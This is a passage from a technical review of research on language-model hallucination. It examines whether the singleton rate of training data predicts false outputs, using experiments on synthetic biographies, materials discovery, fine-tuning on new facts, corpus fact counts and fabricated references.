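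Uzunoglu and colleagues attribute the difference to a shift in the data. They compared how often each element occurs in the training and test sets using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions. It was 0.1006 for the later materials and 0.0078 for the held-out ones. The singleton rate estimates how much of the training data's source is missing from the training set, so it need not predict anything about materials from a different source. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but the comparison pooled all the training sets, so it doesn't show that the sets with extreme singleton rates were also close to the held-out materials.

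The shift probably comes from the addition of materials from GNoME, a Google DeepMind project that predicts new stable crystals. According to the Materials Project's *Database Versions*, these were the largest additions between the two snapshots. It lists 15,483 GNoME materials in December 2024 and another batch in April 2025, whose size it prints as "30,00", presumably a misprint for 30,000. In *Number of materials in GNoME Explorer*, Ballmer, a user of a materials science forum, gives a total of 45,608, which is close to the sum of the two batches.

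GNoME's developers published their work in 2023, before the training data of either model ended (June 2024 for gpt-oss-20b and August 2024 for gemma-3-12b-it). A formula that was new to the database in 2025 may therefore have been in the models' training text, and recalling it would not be a discovery. Such recall could inflate the discovery rates, but it does not readily explain why they rose with the singleton rate, because each model started with the same knowledge at every singleton rate.

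Discoveries rose in both fields and both models, after both stages of training, and whether the model gave one answer or sixteen. The rise also persisted when gpt-oss-20b reasoned for longer or shorter before answering. With sixteen answers, however, a prompt counts as solved if any of them is correct, so a model can score high on discoveries and still hallucinate often. For example, if each answer independently had a 5% chance of being right, the model would solve 56% of the prompts while 95% of its answers were wrong.

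### Several passes through the data

In these training sets, as in the biography experiments, a higher singleton rate also means more distinct items. Uzunoglu and colleagues define a training set's diversity as the number of distinct chemical systems divided by the number of examples. They tried to separate diversity from the singleton rate by training gpt-oss-20b on the same 4,000 materials three or five times, instead of once, during the second stage of training. This left each set's diversity unchanged.

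When models were trained for three or five passes, the steady rise in discoveries disappeared and calibration error grew. At high singleton rates, models trained for one pass made more discoveries than those trained for several. In one version of the paper, Uzunoglu and colleagues explain that the extra passes reduce the effective singleton rate to zero, because the model sees every system at least three times. They argue that the trend should have survived if diversity had caused it.

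The theorem doesn't support this use of the singleton rate, because the rate has to be counted before any repetition, as with selective upweighting. Even if it did, the explanation would be incomplete, because the model had already been trained on another 10,000 materials in the first stage that the experimenters did not repeat.

The growth in calibration error fits the theory better. Miscalibration raises the upper bound on discovery and reduces the lower bound, so a poorly calibrated model may make many or few discoveries at any singleton rate. This makes the loss of the trend compatible with the theory, but almost any other result would have been compatible too. Overfitting could also explain the loss. A model that has memorized 4,000 answers may make worse guesses about new materials, however diverse those answers are. Diversity could therefore still have caused the original trend, and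 the extra passes could have cancelled its benefit.

Uzunoglu and colleagues measured calibration differently from Kalai and Vempala. They defined the model's confidence in a formula as the share of sixteen answers that gave that formula, sorted the formulas into ten bins by confidence, and compared confidence with accuracy on 1,000 test prompts. In single-pass training, the calibration error stayed fairly stable across singleton rates and fell slightly for gpt-oss-20b. This method can detect overconfidence in the model's answers, but it doesn't measure how much of the model's output should consist of unseen statements, which is what matters for Kalai and Vempala's theorem.

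#### Keeping the number of systems fixed

Another control addressed diversity more directly by holding the number of distinct chemical systems at 5,000 while varying the singleton rate. Uzunoglu and colleagues conclude from their controls that diversity alone does not explain the relationship between singletons and discoveries.

Two training sets of four examples each illustrate the idea. One has two iron–oxygen and two silicon–oxygen examples, giving a diversity of 50% and no singletons. The other has one iron–oxygen and three silicon–oxygen examples, giving the same diversity but a singleton rate of 25%, because its counts are less even. The same thing happens in larger sets, so fixing the number of systems removes one confounding factor but leaves the unevenness of the counts.

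A higher singleton rate comes with more even counts in a Pareto sweep but less even counts in the fixed-diversity design. An effect that appears in both designs would be hard to attribute to unevenness, so the fixed-diversity control would be especially useful for studying hallucination. But Uzunoglu and colleagues reported both this control and the runs with several passes only for discovery. Their evidence that hallucination rises with the singleton rate comes entirely from training sets in which diversity also rises.

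#### Singletons from another field

Experiments combining the two fields suggest that missing mass is not the whole explanation. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on 4,000 materials, all from singleton systems, and 4,000 DNA examples whose singleton rate they varied. The model generally made more discoveries in materials science as the singleton rate of the DNA data rose, though not at every step. When all the DNA examples were singletons, the model did slightly better than one trained on the materials alone.

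The share of DNA sequences that appear once cannot estimate how many materials are missing from the training data. If this result is more than noise, varied examples must help the model in some other way, for instance by reducing memorization. A model trained only on DNA made far fewer discoveries in materials science, and the singleton rate of its data made no difference. Uzunoglu and colleagues measured discovery rather than hallucination in this control, as in the others, so it remains unknown whether singletons in one field also increase hallucination in another.

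## Experiments that vary how often each fact is seen

Changing a dataset's singleton rate also changes many other things. Several groups have instead controlled how many times a model sees each fact in training and then asked the model about those facts.

These experiments test whether models get rare facts wrong because they see them too few times to learn them. Kalai and Vempala's bound concerns people missing from the data, so it doesn't need this mechanism, although it is easy to read the mechanism into their theorem. If every fact appears a hundred times, the singleton rate is zero and the bound allows a model that never errs, so any errors must have another cause. Most of the experiments measure errors in prompted recall, which the researchers usually call hallucination.

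### How much repetition a model needs

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, trained transformers from scratch on Google's Knowledge Graph. Each fact in this database consists of a subject, a predicate and an object (for example an album, "track" and the name of a song). No fact appears twice in the data, so a model sees each fact once per pass through the data. The models had between 3 million and 1.6 billion parameters, and the smallest dataset contained about 6.5 million facts. The test gave a model a subject and predicate and counted its answer as wrong if the training data did not list that object for them.

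The models needed 20 or more passes through the training data to get close to their lowest error. Even the largest model, after the longest training, got about 5% of questions about its own training data wrong when it sampled answers from its probabilities. Always giving the most probable answer reduced the error to about 1.5%, but many questions have several correct answers, and the model produced fewer of them this way. For subjects absent from the training data, no model's error fell below 50%, and long training eventually raised it.

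Models made more errors on their training data when trained on ten times as many facts for the same number of passes. Each fact appeared as often as before, so a lack of repetition can't explain the increase. Limited capacity could explain it, at least for the small models. On the 6.5 million facts, the smallest model had half a parameter per fact and the largest had about 250.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a language model can store. They generated biographies of up to 20 million invented people and reworded each biography every time it appeared in training. Apart from the name, each person's details amount to about 47.6 bits, the number of yes-or-no answers needed to identify one combination of birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and pronoun. They used a model's prediction errors to calculate how many bits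 it had learned, then divided this by its number of parameters.

GPT-2 models of many sizes stored at least 2 bits per parameter when trained on each person's details 1,000 times, and at least 1 bit when trained on them 100 times. At these rates, a model with 100 million parameters can store the details of about 4.2 million people after 1,000 exposures each, or about 2.1 million after 100. A model with spare capacity recalls nearly everything, so the number of exposures a fact needs depends on how much of the model's capacity is already used.

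#### Rare facts that crowd out common ones

Allen-Zhu and Li also mixed useful biographies with what they call junk. The useful biographies made up one-eighth of the training text, with 100 exposures each, and the rest described people drawn from a population of 100 million. The amount of useful knowledge stored per parameter fell by a factor of up to 20. It did not fall when the junk described only 1,000 people, each of whom appeared many times.

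This comparison also varies the singleton rate, although Allen-Zhu and Li didn't design it to. With 50,000 useful people, the mixture contains 5 million useful biographies and 35 million junk ones. If the junk people are a random draw, about 70% of the junk biographies describe somebody who appears only once, so the singleton rate of the mixture is about 62%. (The paper gives an average of 0.05 appearances per junk person here, but its stated proportions imply 0.35, so it seems to have left out a factor of seven.) With junk from 1,000 people, the singleton rate is zero. A high singleton rate can therefore damage a model's recall of facts it has seen a hundred times, which the theorem doesn't predict. The same effect could have contributed to the rise in Miao and Kearns's singleton sweeps.

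Most of the damage came from slower learning. Compared with training on 100 exposures without junk, the loss shrank from a factor of 20 at 100 exposures to each useful person's facts to a factor of 3 at 300 exposures and 1.3 at 1,000. Placing a special marker before every useful biography reduced the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to 2. The marker did not change the model's size, so the model already had room for the facts.

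### The plateau before recall appears

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, tracked when recall appears during training. They invented people, 64,000 by default, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of residence. Each attribute had 25 sentence templates. For each person, they used 20 in training and kept five for testing, so a model couldn't succeed by reciting a sentence it had read. Their standard model had 44 million parameters and trained for 16,000 steps of 128 biographies each, or about 32 exposures per person.

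They compared the model's loss on the attributes with a baseline for an ideal model that knows how common each value is but nothing about individuals. For a choice among 200 equally common universities, such a model gives each one a probability of 0.5%. Training went through three phases:

1. The model quickly learned the general statistics and reached the baseline.
2. Its loss stayed at the baseline for a long time, with almost no recall of individuals. This is the plateau.
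3. The loss fell below the baseline as the model began to link people to their attributes.

The length of the plateau was nearly proportional to the population size. Doubling the population halves how often each person appears, so the plateau ended after roughly the same number of exposures per person. Zucchet and colleagues consider two explanations. The optimization itself may be difficult, or there may be a statistical cause, with the model having to see several biographies of the same person before it can learn that the attributes belong to that person. The proportionality favours the statistical explanation.

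During the plateau, the model's attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another, gradually learn to draw on the person's name when the model has to predict an attribute. To test whether this accounts for the delay, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model using the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, and the plateau disappeared. The delay is therefore mainly the time the model needs to develop a way of retrieving facts, after which it stores them faster.

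Limited model capacity is an unlikely cause. The 64,000 biographies contain between 4 and 5 million bits, including names. Even if it stored only one bit per parameter, the model could hold about ten times as much.

#### Uneven repetition

Zucchet and colleagues then made some people appear more often than others. They gave the person at rank i a probability proportional to i^(−α), so that everyone is equally common when α is 0 and the frequencies follow Zipf's law when α is 1. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, whatever the population size. The model can learn how to retrieve facts from a few common people, then use the same mechanism for everyone else. But rare people take longer to learn, so an even distribution is better once the plateau is over. Uneven data therefore helped most when the population was large or the training short. When the distribution was too uneven,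 the plateau grew longer again, probably because the model overfitted to a few people.

If α is 0.7 in the standard setting, the most common person appears about 23,000 times and the least common about 10 times. Almost no one appears exactly once, so the singleton rate is close to zero, as it is with equal frequencies. Miao and Kearns also saw shorter plateaus in their fine-tuning experiments and linked them to lower singleton rates. Uneven frequencies can shorten the plateau without changing the singleton rate, so they may well be the real cause there too.

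One of the paper's supplementary runs shows the effect of exposures within a single model. In a population of 128,000, 8,000 "celebrities" appeared eight times as often as everyone else, or about 89 exposures compared with 11. The model recalled the celebrities' attributes correctly and confidently, but got only about half of the others' attributes right.

A schedule can combine the advantages of both distributions. Zucchet and colleagues trained first on a small group of people and then on everyone equally, and in one such run with 128,000 people the model reached 94.9% accuracy. Training on fewer people throughout did not do as well. A model trained on 83,000 people recalled 97.7% of their attributes, but this is only 63.3% of the attributes of all 128,000. Repetition therefore improved accuracy here without the loss of coverage that selective upweighting risks. This result might also help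 explain why early repetition reduced hallucination in Miao and Kearns's GPT-2 models and late repetition did not, although those models had presumably learned to retrieve facts in their original training.

### Confidence about strangers

Zucchet and colleagues tested the model on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. As soon as the model began to recall the people it had been trained on, it also became more confident about these unseen people. Shortly after the plateau, its loss on their attributes rose above the baseline, which means it was putting high probability on particular wrong answers.

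They call this hallucination, but the theorem counts false answers, and the share of those barely changes. Before the change, a model that has to name a stranger's university spreads its guesses over 200 universities and is right about once in 200 times. Afterwards it may strongly favour one university, but it is right about as often. The loss of calibration still matters because users and filters rely on a model's confidence to detect guesses. Some of that signal survived, since the model remained less confident about strangers than about people it had seen.

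This result need not contradict the argument that pretraining produces calibrated models. The training data included only people from the population, and with 32 exposures each, practically everyone in the population appeared in it. Training therefore did not penalize overconfidence about people the model had not seen. In a web corpus, new people keep appearing, and training penalizes confident wrong guesses about them, so one might expect better calibration. However, Zucchet and colleagues report that gradually enlarging the population during training made little difference.

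### Fine-tuning on facts that are new to the model

In 2024, Gekhman and colleagues reported that fine-tuning a pretrained model on facts new to it makes it give wrong answers to questions it had previously answered correctly, and that these errors increase with the share of new facts. Missing mass can't explain them, because the model gave the right answers before fine-tuning.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) reproduced this result and looked for its cause. They asked Qwen 2.5-1.5B, an openly available model, simple questions such as the capital of a country, repeating each question with different examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as known if the model was consistently right and as new if it was never right. They then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 known and 8,000 new facts, and tested it on known facts left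 out of the fine-tuning.

During the first one or two passes, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the left-out facts peaked at 93%. As it started to memorize the new facts, this accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. The table shows the final results, including runs in which Kaplan and colleagues trained only some of the model's layers.

| Facts used in fine-tuning | Layers that could change | New facts learned | Left-out known facts still correct |
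|---|---|---|---|
| Known and new | All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and new | Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Known and new | Attention only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known only | All | n/a | 95.8% |

The harm came with learning new facts, not with fine-tuning itself, since the model that saw only known facts kept nearly all of its accuracy. Both the learning and the harm depended on the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the text separately.

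A method called self-distillation largely prevented the loss. It adds a penalty when the model's output probabilities drift from those of a frozen copy, saved after one pass through the known facts. The model learned almost as many new facts as without the penalty, and its accuracy on the left-out facts fell by only about 2 points. On ordinary instruction data, where facts are incidental, standard fine-tuning lowered accuracy by 7.4 points from its peak but only 2.6 from the model's starting point, so the practical damage may be smaller than the controlled experiment suggests.

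#### Bergadena and Loc_fcfb46ee

To find out why learning new facts does harm, Kaplan and colleagues taught the model that invented places lie in real countries. Some places had names that combined parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million invented places, the city-like names reduced its accuracy on real places by 39 points, but the identifiers never reduced it by more than 4, however many places the model learned. The loss grew as the names became more like real ones. With 10,000 places, it was 2.1, 3.8, 7.2 and 10.3 points for four increasing degrees of resemblance.

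Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with old ones whose names have similar internal representations. In their simplified model of memory, learning one fact changes the score of an answer to another question by

> push towards the new answer × overlap between the two names

Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also moves the model towards placing Milan in Greece. Over many new facts, the expected disturbance grows with the number of new facts multiplied by their mean squared overlap with the old name.

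The direction is convincing, but the formula doesn't fit the results when used with the similarities that the paper reports, which are 0.45 for the identifiers and 0.71 for the city-like names, on a scale where 1 means identical. A million identifiers give about 1,000,000 × 0.45² = 202,500, and 10,000 city-like names give 10,000 × 0.71² ≈ 5,000. By the formula, the identifiers should have done far more damage, but they caused a drop of at most 4 points, while the names caused a drop of 10.3. Kaplan and colleagues present the formula as qualitative, and the raw similarities may overstate the relevant overlap, since the representations of unrelated words often share a large component.

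The experiment is also evidence against limited capacity as the cause of the 39-point loss, since a million identifiers take up about as much room as a million names. It does not test a model that is short of space. Specifying one of about 200 countries takes about 8 bits, so the million answers amount to 8 million bits, while the model can hold 3 billion bits by the two-bit rule. Even a full model would have to give up well under 1% of its contents to make room for the answers.

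#### A whole type of fact that is new

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, used 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, death year, subject and university. They first taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of them through reworded biographies, leaving the other 1,000 new to the model. They then used half of the 2,000 as known facts for fine-tuning and the other half as a test. The dataset, *Biography-Reasoning*, also contains questions that require a short chain of reasoning about the same facts.

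When all the fine-tuning questions were about known people, the model answered about 54% of the test questions correctly, averaged over the four question types. When all the fine-tuning questions of one type, such as universities, were about new people, accuracy on that type fell to about 25%. Accuracy on the other three types fell by only 1.5 points on average, and accuracy on a separate test of real facts fell by 3.5 points.

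The proportion of new facts mattered less than whether a type included any known facts. A small number of new facts did severe damage when they were the only examples of their type, but much less when the type also included known facts. Some of this damage may come from a lack of practice recalling known facts of that type, and a training run that left the type out would show how much.

Dang and colleagues trace the errors to the model's attention, which shifted from the person's name toward the surrounding words as the share of new facts grew. The errors spread mainly to questions with similar wording. After the model learned new facts through one reasoning task, its accuracy fell by 16.6 points on questions with similar words but a different meaning, and by 6.7 points on questions with the same meaning in different words.

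They also found that putting some known facts at the end of training is a simple remedy. When known facts made up the final 20% of training, accuracy nearly matched that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same facts in at random helped less. The remedy also worked for types of fact that the final portion didn't cover, which suggests that new facts disrupt retrieval more than they erase what the model has stored.

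#### Where the explanations disagree

Both studies find that damage spreads through superficial similarity, between similar names in Kaplan and colleagues' study and between similarly worded questions in Dang and colleagues'. They disagree about where the damage occurs. Kaplan and colleagues reproduced it by training only the feed-forward layers. Zucchet and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on new people, and recall of the original population collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new people. The attention patterns stayed stable throughout, and a small network without attention layers behaved the same way.

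Dang and colleagues tested their explanation by penalizing changes in the output of the attention layers. Accuracy improved on the type with new facts and on the real-world questions. But on the real-world questions, attention to the names fell further with the penalty than without it, so restored attention to names can't explain the improvement on those questions.

The difference may come from how many of the training facts the model already knew. Half of Kaplan and colleagues' fine-tuning facts were known, so looking up the name usually helped. In Dang and colleagues' harshest setting, the model knew none of the answers of a given type, so the name was no help until the model had memorized the new people. A model needed 20 passes through the data to learn most of its training facts, but their standard runs lasted three. Such a model may learn to guess from the wording of the question. This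 is similar to an older explanation of hallucination after fine-tuning, which is that fine-tuning teaches models to answer whether or not they know. Kaplan and colleagues argue against that explanation because the random identifiers did so little harm, but their evidence comes from training that included many known facts.

### An experiment to separate the causes

Slow learning, limited capacity and interference play no part in the missing-mass argument, but all three could contribute to a curve of hallucination against the singleton rate. Each explanation predicts a different remedy:

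| Cause | Change that should reduce the falsehoods | People the falsehoods are about |
|---|---|---|
| Slow learning | More rewordings of every biography | Those in the data, especially the rare ones |
| Limited capacity | A larger model, given enough training | Those in the data |
| Interference | Random identifiers instead of names | Those in the data whose names resemble others |
| Missing mass | Only a sample that covers more of the source | Those outside the data |

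An experimenter could draw one sample of biographies from a known source, count the singletons, and use that sample in every run, which would keep the singleton rate and the missing mass fixed. The runs would vary the number of wordings of each biography (1, 10 or 100), the model size, and whether the biographies use names or identifiers. They should cover all combinations, since a larger model may also learn faster and have less interference. Further runs could train on half of the people first and the other half later, to compare interference during fine-tuning with interference in mixed data.

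After each run, the model would answer questions about the people in the sample and also write biographies without a prompt. Suppose 30% of the training biographies are singletons. If more wordings and a larger model bring recall error close to zero, but the model still invents people in about 30% of its unprompted biographies, missing mass best explains the remaining false biographies. If the false biographies nearly disappear along with the recall errors, they came from poor storage, and the model must have become miscalibrated to avoid inventing people.

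Part of this test requires no new training. Anyone with the fine-tuned models from the singleton sweeps could sort the false biographies those models generate by whether the name occurs in the training data.

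## Fact counts in real training corpora and errors in trained models

Some developers publish their models' training data, so researchers can count how often a fact occurs there and compare the count with the model's errors. These comparisons use real text instead of invented biographies. But they leave more room for other explanations, because researchers don't control how often each fact appears, and common facts differ from rare ones in more than frequency.

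### Documents that mention both question and answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) made an early count of this kind in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They used software that recognizes people, places and other entities to count the documents, in 2.1 terabytes of text, that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. For a question about where the poet Dante was born, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They then put the questions to models trained on the same text, with four answered questions as examples in each prompt, and accepted only exact answers.

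Accuracy rose with the document count in every model. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of the questions right when about ten documents mentioned both entities and more than 55% when about 10,000 did. People who could see the relevant background text did best on the questions with few documents, so those questions were not simply harder.

To test for a causal link, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the web collection C4, then trained it again after removing the matching documents for 100 questions from each frequency band, which made up about 30% of C4. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had had many matching documents but hardly changed on those with few, because the first model had already got most of those wrong. Most of the first model's errors on rare facts were therefore failures to learn something present in the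 data, as in the controlled exposure experiments, rather than a result of missing mass.

The curve is of little use for testing the theorem, which is about facts absent from the training data. Kandpal and colleagues dropped every question with a count of zero, because a zero probably meant that the software had missed a name. Their lowest band covers one to ten documents, so it mixes facts seen once with facts seen several times.

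A count of one may not mean that a fact appears once in the training data. When Kandpal and colleagues read matching documents for 300 questions, only 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant. If the same proportions hold for rare facts, a question's only matching document usually doesn't state the answer. Trivia questions measure errors in prompted recall rather than the hallucination rate.

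### A base model with a published corpus

The theorem is about base models, which have only been through pretraining. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-7B, a base model whose training data are public. They took copies of the model saved at different stages of pretraining and tested them on 1,197 facts, such as the capital of France, in 12 languages. For each fact, they counted the documents in the model's training corpus, Dolma, that contain both the subject and the answer.

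The correlation between the logarithm of the count and the probability of a correct answer was 0.95 after about 125 billion tokens of training and 0.93 after 1.7 trillion. This correlation is for averages over many facts, and frequency predicts the result for any single fact less well. In English, the best simple rule was to predict a correct answer whenever at least 108 documents contained the pair, which worked for 82% of the facts. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so always predicting a correct answer would have worked almost as well. Judging from these figures, probably only a few dozen of the English facts were below the cut-off, so the test included very few singletons, if any.

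Counts for the other languages can be misleading. The model sometimes recalled a fact that was rare in a language such as Catalan, mainly because English documents repeated it. If a fact appears once in Catalan and a thousand times in English, a search for the Catalan names may wrongly classify it as a singleton. A search can also overcount a fact in French, because "France" and "Paris" are spelled the same in English and the search pools the two languages.

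### Names that occur exactly once

Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LUMOS*, came closer to isolating singletons. They searched the training data of OLMo 2, a later model family, for the exact names of entities listed in two public databases. Their rare group consists of entities whose name appears exactly once in the pretraining corpus. Another language model wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages, and OLMo 2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters answered them.

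On rare facts, the models' answers were right 54% of the time. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, scored 84%. The gap was smaller in larger models. A model may therefore retain something about a fact it has seen once but fail to use it in an answer. This is another reason not to equate errors about singletons with the missing mass.

However, counting names that occur once misses facts that occur once about people and places with thousands of mentions, such as what a well-known mayor had for lunch. Most singleton facts could well be of this kind. Kandpal and colleagues found that when the question and answer entities appeared together in fewer than five documents, the count of either entity alone no longer predicted accuracy.

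Some of the names that appear only once may also be artefacts. DBpedia, one of the databases, takes its entries from Wikipedia, where an article usually repeats the name of its subject. If a DBpedia name appears only once in a corpus that includes Wikipedia, it may be an unusual variant of a name that the corpus contains in other forms.

Ye and colleagues also asked about events after March 2025, which the models could not have seen. The largest model got about 44% of these questions right, compared with 80–83% for material in its training data. But the researchers had removed every question that any of the three models could answer without seeing the answer options, which lowers the score. The comparison also doesn't measure missing mass, because news from after the cutoff comes from a different source than the training data.

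### Fabricated references

Kalai and Vempala expect few real references to books and articles to be singletons, except for papers so recent that nobody has had time to list them. Most invented references should therefore have a cause other than singletons.

Models invent references at very different rates. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), Walters and Wilder checked 636 references and found that GPT-3.5 had made up 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reports fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4%, with 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. *New sources of inaccuracy?* (Shao, 2025) mentions a rate of 0.6% for ChatGPT on scientific topics with a broad consensus.

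Differences in the singleton rate are unlikely to explain a tenfold range on the same task. Kandpal and colleagues counted relevant documents for the same questions in five corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the counts, so large collections of web text seem to repeat much the same facts. But the comparison mostly covers common facts, and corpora could differ more in their singletons.

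#### Model size and topic

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten references on each of 24 topics. They scored each reference from 0 to 1 for authenticity and relevance. For 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, they fitted this curve:

> quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic in the OpenAlex database, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) keeps the result between 0 and 1. For a topic with a million works, the curve gives 0.25 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.81 for one with 405 billion. For a topic with a thousand works, it gives 0.08 and 0.51 for the same two sizes. On this curve, making a model ten times larger has the same effect as multiplying the number of works on the topic by about 1,600.

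The strong effect of model size suggests that invented references result from limited capacity, as Kalai and Vempala proposed. The verification tool failed to confirm 42% of the references from the Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 13% of those from the one with 405 billion. If the two models learned from largely the same text, as models in a family often do, they had about the same singleton rate. The smallest Llama model gave nine references for political science, and eight of them were Robert Dahl's book *Polyarchy* with different years of publication. The book is not rare, so rarity can hardly explain the invented years.

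The curve explains only 60% of the variation. S is the number of works on a topic, not the number of times a paper appears in the training data, which Smith and colleagues never saw. One of these researchers also co-founded the service that checked the references. In a comparison with human reviewers, the service never accepted an invented reference but failed to confirm 17 real ones, so it probably overstates fabrication slightly.

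#### Citation counts

A paper's citation count is a more direct stand-in for how often its reference occurs in training data. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) had GPT-4.1 recommend 100 computer science papers and looked each one up. Fifteen references were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some wrong details, and 17 described papers that don't exist. Among the real papers, GPT-4.1 gave more accurate details for those with more citations (correlation 0.75).

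This correlation can't show whether rarely cited papers lead to more invention, because an invented paper has no citations to count. Niimi also split all 100 references at the median citation count and found average scores of 1.245 for the upper half and 0.725 for the lower, on a scale from 0 (invented) to 2 (correct). The split must have included the 17 invented papers. If they were counted as having no citations, they all fell into the lower half, and removing them raises that half's average to about 1.09. Most of the difference would then come from counting invented papers as uncited. A better design would start from a list of real papers with known citation counts and ask the model to complete their references.

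The extended version, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025), puts the midpoint of the improvement at around 90 citations and near-verbatim recall at around 1,200. Titles and first authors were accurate at lower citation counts than journals and page numbers. A paper with 90 citations has appeared in at least 90 reference lists, though the training data may include only some of them. GPT-4.1 therefore seems to make mistakes about many papers that appeared in its training data much more than once.

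The singleton explanation might still fit recent papers, which have had less time to be repeated. *GhostCite* (2026) found that the share of invented references rose from 27.61% for those dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025. But the model chooses the date of an invented reference, so the trend may partly reflect a tendency to choose recent dates. Papers published after a model was trained are also absent from its training data, so they are not singletons. And the rate for 2000 is still far above zero, although papers from that year have had decades to be repeated.

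### Why chatbots are poor test subjects

Most of these studies tested chatbots, which developers train after pretraining to follow instructions and give better answers. This post-training makes the models easier to question, which is why *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025), which compares entity counts in Dolma with models' answers, uses instruction-tuned versions. But post-training also makes the models unsuitable for testing the bound.

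Two of the 26 models in the biomedical comparison responded to a substantial share of the prompts with refusals stating that they couldn't supply reliable references. Smith and colleagues discouraged such refusals by instructing the models to provide only the list, without commentary. Niimi notes that requiring structured output without explanations effectively prevented "I don't know" as an answer. Fabrication rates therefore depend partly on whether the prompt allows the model to decline.

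Many chatbots can also search the web, and then their answers no longer depend only on what they learned in training. Retrieval can remove the link between fact counts and errors that the corpus studies measure. When Kandpal and colleagues added three relevant Wikipedia paragraphs to each prompt, their models no longer had low accuracy on rare facts.

OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 suggest that post-training can damage calibration. Ye and colleagues asked their instruction-tuned models whether their own answers were right. The smallest model was right about its answers to 28% of the academic questions it had seen in training and 61% of one set of unseen questions. It would have scored 24% and 66% by calling every answer wrong, so it seems to have called nearly all of them wrong. The largest model scored 84% on the same academic questions, about what it would have scored by calling every answer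 right. These verdicts are a poor measure of a model's knowledge, though they are not the statement probabilities in the theorem.

Without a measure of miscalibration, no hallucination rate from a chatbot, however low, could count against the bound.

### Counting singletons in natural text

None of these studies measured the singleton rate of a real pretraining corpus and compared it with the hallucination rate of the base model. Liu and colleagues had a suitable model and corpus, but they tested the model on chosen facts. Calculating a singleton rate requires counting every fact of a given type in the corpus, including those that no question set would cover.

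Paraphrases make it difficult to count how often a fact appears in a corpus. Suppose a search finds 1,000 sentences that state a birthday, and 300 of the birthdays appear only once, which gives a singleton rate of 30%. If the search missed one rewording for each of 100 of those birthdays, the true rate is 200 out of 1,100, or 18%. Two people with the same name and birthday cause the opposite error, because the search counts two singletons as one repeated fact.

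Even a plain string search needs care. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) counts phrases in open corpora by adding up separate searches for capital and small initial letters and for straight and curly apostrophes. It also warns that Dolma only approximates the text OLMo 2 learned from. An approximate corpus may be good enough for facts with thousands of mentions, but one extra document can turn an absent fact into a singleton, or a singleton into a repeated fact.

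The boundaries between facts are also unclear, so the singleton rate depends on which ones an experimenter counts. Kalai and Vempala point out that a report of someone's lunch at a restaurant also implies that the person has eaten there. If two documents describe different lunches the same person had there, each lunch is a singleton, but the fact that the person has eaten there occurs twice.

Birthdays would avoid much of this trouble, since each person has only one and few sentence patterns express it. An experimenter could extract them from the exact training data of an open base model, merge different spellings and translations of each name, and count the birthdays that appear only once. The model would then have to generate text without being asked questions. If one in a thousand of its texts mentioned a birthday, the experimenter would need a million texts to collect a thousand birthdays,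 and would have to check each one against records that also cover obscure people.

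## How closely the measured numbers match the bound

Unlike the corpus studies, the controlled experiments recorded both the singleton rate and the hallucination rate, so their numbers can be put directly into Kalai and Vempala's inequality. In that inequality, a model's hallucination rate is at least the singleton rate minus miscalibration and two error terms.

This inequality is a theorem, so a correlation between the two rates can't confirm it. If its assumptions hold, practically every model satisfies it, including models that show the opposite correlation. Suppose a badly trained model hallucinates 90% of the time at a singleton rate of 20%, and 60% of the time at a singleton rate of 50%. Its hallucination rate falls as the singleton rate rises, but it is above the lower bound both times. If a measurement fell below the bound, the theorem would still hold, and the cause would be data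 that violated an assumption, a measurement error, or one of the rare exceptions that δ allows for.

Experiments can still test whether the assumptions hold for a particular dataset and whether a change in the lower bound predicts a change in hallucination. They can also measure how far real models' hallucination rates are above the bound.

### Whether the samples fit the assumptions

Kalai and Vempala describe a world that meets their assumptions exactly. In it, the true facts are a random sample of all possible statements, arranged in random order, and the fact at position i has a probability proportional to i^(−k) for some constant k. Miao and Kearns's synthetic biographies come close to this, since both the facts and their repetition counts are random.

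Films are less random, because a director often stays with one genre, but this hardly affects the floor. The proof only needs each unseen statement to be hard to guess. At δ = 0.05, the floor drops by about three percentage points for every 0.1% chance that the most believable unseen statement is true. To guess an unseen film row, someone who knew only the training rows would have to name the cast, title, director, genre and year of a film they had never read about, and the chance of that is practically zero.

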